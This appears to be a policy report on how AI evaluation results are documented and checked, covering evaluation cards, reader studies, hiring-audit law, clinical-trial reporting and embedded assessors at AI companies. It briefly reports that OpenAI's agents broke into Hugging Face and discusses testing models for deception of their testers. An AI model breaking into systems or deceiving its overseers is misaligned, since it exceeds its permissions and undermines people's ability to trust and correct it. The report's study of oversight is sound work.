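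According to the principles Reuel and colleagues publish on the Evaluation Cards platform, it never estimates a missing score, and it shows undisclosed fields alongside disclosed ones. Their paper describes one exception. The page omits the voluntary field for whether a benchmark is still in use when that field is empty. It was empty for every benchmark, so readers would have had no sign that a benchmark's status was unknown.

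A neat label can also suggest that somebody has checked the product. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) about labels for AI models that resemble the EU's energy labels, with colours and an overall grade. One engineer thought the label would create trust because "it's approved by professionals". The head of an AI start-up said that people who know the label no longer have to read the sources, but elsewhere in the interview he doubted that he could rely on a label and said he would prefer to test models himself.

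Other research on whether labels increase trust is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which labels made people trust AI more and another that found no such effect. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a further experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. A short format therefore does not always make readers overconfident.

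A completeness percentage carries a similar risk. The Evaluation Cards record for MMLU-Pro has 26 of its 28 fields filled, or 93%, but 98% of the 5,079 results on that benchmark lack at least one setting that an engineer would need to rerun the test. The 93% measures how fully the benchmark is documented, and a reader would be badly wrong to take it as a measure of the scores' quality. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as proof of good evaluation, and admit that they cannot fully prevent this.

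### What studies of readers have found

Readers often misunderstand the terms on a card. Fischer and colleagues tested a label for an image classifier, on which "robustness" meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs. One interviewee thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, or makes things up. The researchers counted 18 remarks that showed confusion about robustness, 15 about accuracy, 20 about how the label combined its measures into a grade and 14 about the colours, though one person may have made several of these remarks. The interviewees also made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions.

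The label seems to have changed what people thought was important. When interviewees talked about AI in general, they made 15 comments about the quality of a model's predictions. When they discussed the label, which also displayed energy use, they mentioned energy and accuracy 20 times each. Fischer and colleagues welcome this as a nudge towards sustainability, but the same effect could lead readers to overlook a risk that the label omits. Part of the shift probably came from the interview, since the researchers asked people to rate the properties on the label.

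Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, gave 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning an ordinary model card for a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Almost half of them could not correctly say what the model did. Some took it for a general text classifier, and one mistook the dataset's name for the model's. The developers had documented the original model and the adapted version on separate cards, and having to combine information from both was one source of confusion.

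Crisan and colleagues also interviewed ten experts. One of them at first thought a model performed well for a particular group of people, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the score was based on. This is only one case, but it shows how a sample size beside a score can correct a false belief. The sample size needs to be prominent, because even an expert overlooked it at first.

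The team then built an interactive card with plainer language, warnings and a way to try the model on new sentences. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found it easier to read and understand. But they had all seen the ordinary card first and received a demonstration of the new one, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Two analysts objected to adding more guidance on ethics and safety because it could create a false sense of security.

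Bogucka and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read a short card about one invented supermarket system and a full report about another. One system was a checkout that recognises faces, and the other was a camera that reads number plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system it described. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

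| Readers | Email rating with report | Email rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Emails were rated much higher with the card than with the report (3.33 against 2.12 on average), and the task took less time. But the ratings measured how well people argued, and nobody tested whether they understood the systems. An email earned a high mark if it was specific, made a clear recommendation and drew on risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card had sections on those same subjects. Someone who misread an accuracy figure and confidently recommended the system could still have scored well. Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complicated decision, and one developer suspected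 that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

EvalCards has had no user study, and the only evidence on how readers use Evaluation Cards comes from 12 interviews by the Evaluation Cards team. The team asked interviewees to think aloud while using the platform. It recruited them through its own networks and acknowledges that it may have missed critical views. No newer trial of either format appears to have checked readers' conclusions against the facts.

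### What a better design can prevent

The main reply to these problems is to add a plain summary to the full record. Evaluation Cards has two reader modes, which draw on the same data and award no grades. Research mode lists the missing settings and the differences between test set-ups. Summary mode, the default, displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" when the prompt is missing. It also gives each benchmark three short notes, on what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

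| Feature | False belief it can prevent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary over full detail | That an average applies to every risk, or that two scores came from the same conditions | Readers may never open the detail, or the separate scores may not exist |
| Fixed "main caveat" line | That the benchmark has no important weakness | It does not describe problems with a particular run |
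| Omissions shown | That a blank means a good result | It does not explain why the information is missing |
| No grades | That somebody has approved the model | Readers may treat the completeness score as a grade |

The layered design depends heavily on what the top layer contains. Policy staff told the interviewers that they had little time for technical detail, so many will probably read only the summary, much as most clinicians reportedly ignored the health-software cards. But summary mode replaces the differences between set-ups with a general caveat, and the description of the metric with a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the summary would need to name the harness, because readers who miss it will misunderstand the score.

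The caveat line has a different limit because it applies to the benchmark as a whole, not to each result. It could include a warning that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness, but it could not specify which harness produced the 99.9%. The software that writes the benchmark descriptions behind these notes also checks that they are accurate but not that they are complete, so a caveat can be true while a more important one is missing. A reporting rule could also require whoever ran the test to write a caveat for each result.

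Warnings about missing information work best when omissions are fairly rare. On the platform's page for GPT-5, 202 of 213 results lack at least one of the basic settings. Readers who see the same warning on 95% of results may stop noticing it, and it does little to help them decide which results to trust more. A summary could show its most visible warnings only for omissions that might change a decision, such as a missing safety test, and leave the rest to research mode.

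None of the four features includes a margin of error. Reuel and colleagues could calculate one for many benchmarks from the score and the number of questions, but it would cover only the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. The tester has to repeat the test to measure variation between runs, or admit that nobody measured it.

### Whether scattered reports mislead more

Without a common summary, readers rely on whatever page they find. Three organisations have reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and their figures range from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. Someone who reads only one of those pages has no reason to suspect that the other figure exists. Evaluation Cards shows the scores together, so the reader at least learns that the scores differ.

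Marketing can also reassure readers more than a blank cell on an EvalCard would. Qwen's release blog mentioned training in 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones the company had tested. The sample EvalCard lists 63 tested languages, which Dhar and colleagues worked out from the benchmarks. Google's blog gave no concrete findings from its safety review of Gemini Flash 2.0. A reader might still conclude that the model had done well, whereas the card's empty safety section shows that no public result supports this.

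Combining reports can introduce new errors. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, their software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. If the software treats two benchmarks as one, the platform can show a disagreement that does not exist. The platform lists MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta. The gap could come from the test set-up, or two versions of the model may be listed under the same name.

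Scattered reports sometimes differ little. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models have results from at least two organisations, and the platform found gaps above its threshold for only six model entries. A reader who found only one source would usually have seen a score similar to those in the others.

Scattered reports probably mislead readers more than a summary that states the test conditions, says what is missing and links to its sources. A card with a single unexplained number is harder to defend, because readers may trust it enough to stop looking. Dhar and colleagues suggest comparing concise and detailed versions to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. The trial should also give a third group the original scattered pages. Researchers could ask all three groups to judge from an average like OLMo's 80.6 which of two models handles toxic requests better,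 and count "impossible to tell" as the correct answer.

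## Whether self-reported evaluations hold developers to account

Civil-society groups and professional evaluators think mandatory reporting requires too little of developers, who complain that it requires too much. Even a reader who understands every figure in an evaluation report has to trust the company that supplied it, and these critics doubt that such trust is enough. If nobody checks the reports, a developer can satisfy the law with a false one. The critics also fear that legislators who have obtained a report will feel less need to require tests by outsiders.

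### Critics who want more than a form

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). She argued that this practice can bias the results and make them harder to apply outside the test setting.

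Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made a broader case against disclosure laws in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies supply it clearly, and people read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps usually fails, because people receive far more disclosures than they could read. Legislators keep passing these laws because they cost the government little and offend few people, and the laws can take the place of regulation that would work better.

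Their argument mainly concerns ordinary consumers, such as borrowers and patients. An evaluation report could do some good with far fewer readers. If one researcher finds a serious error in it and a newspaper reports the error, customers who never open the report may still benefit. But the researcher can only find the error if the report contains enough detail to check.

By 2026 much of the debate had moved on to outside assessment, and critics were cautious about that too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Access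 lets an assessor gather evidence, but readers still need to know what the assessor found.

Working evaluators made similar complaints in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, described transparency as "quite poor overall right now". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, wanted the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because the companies have all the bargaining power.

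### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has tried something close to a mandatory evaluation report. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

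The summary must include an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50% of white men, the highest rate, and 35% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.70. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

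In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice to candidates.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters make up their own minds can decide that the law does not apply, without telling anyone. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have one outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this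 "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not cover it, and publish nothing. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city did little to find the missing audits. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

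Fines reach $1,500 for repeat violations, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could in theory cost more than $500,000. The low chance of being caught was therefore probably a bigger weakness than the size of the fine.

CDT cites the law as an example of rules that were too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The example also weakens the case for relying on independent audits alone. The law required such audits, but the auditor's independence made little difference when the employer decided whether to have an audit at all.

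A law on AI developers can avoid this by basing the duty on facts that outsiders can observe, such as a model's public release, and by requiring any company that claims an exemption to file a statement explaining why. The state laws on frontier developers already do better than Local Law 144, since few companies have more than $500 million in annual revenue and their releases attract wide attention. Outsiders are much less likely to notice when a company starts using a new model only internally.

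### Checklists and clinical trials

Scientists have better measurements of what happens when a standard report is required. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should describe, such as how the researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. In the IICARus trial (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019), the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its normal process or to one that asked authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist. Trained reviewers then checked the accepted papers against the guidelines without knowing which process each had gone through.

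None of the 340 papers in the normal group or the 332 in the checklist group complied fully. Full compliance was a demanding target, but only one individual item clearly improved: the description of animal housing and care, which rose from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. Hair and colleagues concluded that asking for a checklist was not enough, and suggested stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few important items.

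There is some evidence for that suggestion. In 2013 the *Nature* journals introduced a checklist for life-science papers that emphasised four items: randomisation, blinding, the choice of sample size and the exclusion of data. A 2019 study by Macleod and colleagues found that the share of the journals' animal papers reporting all the relevant items rose from zero to only about one in six, while the share among similar papers in other journals hardly changed. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the *Nature* journals may explain some of the improvement.

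Clinical trials are a closer parallel because reporting is a legal duty. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, in a set format and normally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) by the end of the study. The Food and Drug Administration could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

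This is a poor record, but better than an earlier one. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that sponsors reported only 13.4% of trials within a year, though under older rules and for a different set of trials. DeVito and colleagues also found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which is mildly encouraging for a law aimed at large AI firms.

Unlike Local Law 144, the trial registry lets outsiders see which results are due, because sponsors have to register a trial near its start. Goldacre's group runs a public website that names the sponsors who are late. There is no comparable register of the employers that use hiring software, or of the evaluations that AI developers have begun. Preregistration would let researchers count missing AI results in the same way, but they still could not tell whether the posted results were true.

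### What three developers reported about biological and chemical tests

Frontier developers already publish fairly long reports on their models, and researchers have used the STREAM standard to see what those reports omit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the evaluations independently, settled disagreements in meetings, and invited each company's safety team to comment. The study's three researchers had all helped write STREAM.

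Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 can apply to any one test. Of those 23, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight were met in full. No single report came close to meeting 16 on any test. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

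The differences were clearest on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model has to find the mistakes in laboratory procedures. All three companies had used a version of it.

| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the VCT score | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' score on the VCT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample question from any of the benchmarks | No | No | No |
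| Full account of how the developer drew out the model's best performance | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion about risk | No | No | No |

The first two items are easy to supply, since at least one company had already done so and human scores are often available in the paper that introduced a benchmark. They can also change how a reader sees a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the VCT, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

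The other three items are harder. Sample questions and detailed accounts of prompts and tools raise the security and trade-secret concerns that STREAM handles through redaction and attestation. A published question could also end up in another model's training data, though publishing only one limits that risk. The last item is difficult because some companies judge all the evidence together and may not know in advance which combination of results would change their minds.

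The three reports are a small and favourable sample. The researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, and some other companies had published too little to compare. The reports also predate STREAM, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The study is good evidence that even developers among the more transparent omit different information, including some that all of them could easily have supplied on a common form.

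### What a form gives to someone who checks

Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that a common format lets outsiders check results. Suppose a company reports 80% on a benchmark, and an outside tester gets 65%. The company can attribute the gap to its prompt, harness or number of attempts if it never published them. If it did publish them, the tester can repeat those conditions, and the company will find a different result much harder to explain.

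OpenAI's VCT result shows both the value of this information and its limits. The company stated that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report was accurate, but its easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. Readers learned this because someone outside the company ran the harder version, and OpenAI's description of its own version helped them understand why the results differed.

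Missing information is also easier to notice when every developer has to address the same items. STREAM made it possible to say that Google had left out human scores that the other two had included. But noticing a gap achieves little unless somebody can demand an explanation. How thoroughly a regulator checks also matters, since the comptroller's staff found potential violations on the same websites that the city department had already reviewed.

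Supporters sometimes add that legislators can start with reports and bring in enforcement later. In some cases the government may already have the powers it needs. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and public procurement already provide a mandate for more rigorous evaluation. An agency could, for instance, refuse to buy a model until its developer reported its test conditions and let the agency repeat some of the tests. This would have less effect on a developer that sells little to the government. A power to punish can also go unused for years, as it did with the clinical-trial fines.

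### Audit cards

If outsiders do the checking, readers need to know something about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard set of facts to accompany an evaluation, either as a separate document or as a section of a model card. An audit card has six kinds of content, and evaluators should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations for each. Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 existing reports on frontier systems, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

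| Content | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What | Purpose of the test, and when its findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Procedure and interpretation of scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Independent review, and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing, time and funding | 0.35 |
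| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the evaluators | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on integrity, the information a reader would need to judge whether the evaluators were independent. Seven of the reports came from outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes), and all seven scored zero on this measure. Overall, the outside reports were only slightly more informative than the 13 from developers, averaging about 0.98 against 0.80. Independent testers evidently can also omit awkward details, whether deliberately or because they didn't think to include them.

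The scores measure how much a report discloses, so an evaluator could get full marks by disclosing that nobody had reviewed its work. An audit card is therefore open to the same objection as the developer's own report, because readers have to take its claims on trust. But it makes some claims easier to check. A journalist can often find out whether the evaluator has a consulting contract with a company, even though outsiders may never learn whether that company's secret test was fair.

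SecureBio's review of GPT-6 Astra shows how useful such facts can be. The review used AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators and resembles an audit card. According to NPR, the disclosure said that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio got four, after reducing the scope of its work. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader who knows this will put less weight on a finding that the testers saw nothing alarming.

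### Assessors inside the company

Most outside testers receive a nearly finished model and question it over the internet. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A standardised report on a released model has the same limitation. To examine problems that arise during development, an assessor needs access to unfinished models, the staff who work on them and internal logs.

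Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give embedded assessors any further information they request, unless a company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to follow. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, in a more mature system, to a government agency. Nuclear plants, banks and meat processors already have on-site inspectors, but in the United States those inspectors generally work for the government, and the companies cannot refuse them entry.

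AI companies still negotiate the terms of outside assessments themselves. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give assessors access like that of employees. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that of employees.

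The Transluce pilot is due to run for six weeks from early December. Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, and will work with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

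Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with six people for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can talk to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own account supports the general complaint about limited access.

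Even an assessor with enough access may not have enough time. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. A law that gave assessors access but did not ensure they had enough staff could therefore produce a fairly superficial review.

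### Who controls publication

The pilots differ on what the assessors may publish. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model often deceived its testers, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. This is a form of confidential filing, except that the recipient is part of the organisation being assessed.

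Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

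That rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or speaking loosely. But it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that on-site work is supposed to uncover. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is a useful safeguard, but readers will learn only that something is missing.

Some earlier arrangements restricted evaluators more. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR still published that it had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon, so requiring approval does not always keep out unflattering results. But readers cannot know whether METR softened any wording to get approval.

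OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that publication would reveal to attackers, but less sense for a finding that a company's safety tests are weak, particularly if customers start using the model in the meantime. A fixed deadline would prevent the developer from postponing publication indefinitely.

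In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called for full editorial control and a time-limited redaction process. They would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement does not meet these terms because it also excludes internal models as a category. A law could set the forum's terms as a minimum, so that a small non-profit would not have to negotiate them with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

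### Who pays, and the conflicts that follow

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing and provide equipment and workspace. METR told NPR's reporters, through its published disclosures, that it also takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products and computing. It acknowledged that this benefit and its need for access to unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

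Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and an unfavourable report could hurt sales that both firms want. The AI Evaluator Forum says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This arrangement appears hard to reconcile with that condition.

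Goodfire's role at OpenAI is less clearly an audit. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training and will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a legislature should be wary of counting it as independent oversight.

Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave few assessors. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and people with the necessary skills have often worked at or alongside AI companies. Requiring assessors to disclose personal ties and wait before changing jobs is more practical. Direct financial ties are easier to avoid, because a company can fund an assessment without choosing the assessor or paying them directly.

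The best evidence on this question comes from a study of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers took a random group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

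The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. An emission reading is also simpler to repeat than an investigation of a model's behaviour. Even so, the results support charging AI developers a levy and letting a public body assign the assessors. The same body could have a second team repeat a sample of each assessor's tests. The body would also need protection from the companies' influence, since a small fund run by people who hope to work for a developer would recreate much of the same conflict of interest.

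### Whether reports displace stronger rules

The fear that reporting will displace stronger oversight is difficult to test, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done otherwise. California's history gives it only limited support. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators settled for the disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025, so disclosure did not cause the stricter bill to fail. Illinois has since adopted similar disclosure duties and added a yearly audit of compliance, which suggests that a reporting law can also make stronger rules easier to pass.

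Outside assessment can also displace regulation. In September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent assessment, and NPR took it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. OpenAI presents its new assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under that accord. Even careful assessments may give politicians a reason to let the companies set the terms of assessment.

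A legislature that starts with reporting can limit this risk in the statute. It could state that filing a report is no defence if the report is false, and require a regulator to check a random sample each year and publish how many reports it checked and how many failed. The next legislature would then have a record if the regulator had checked none.
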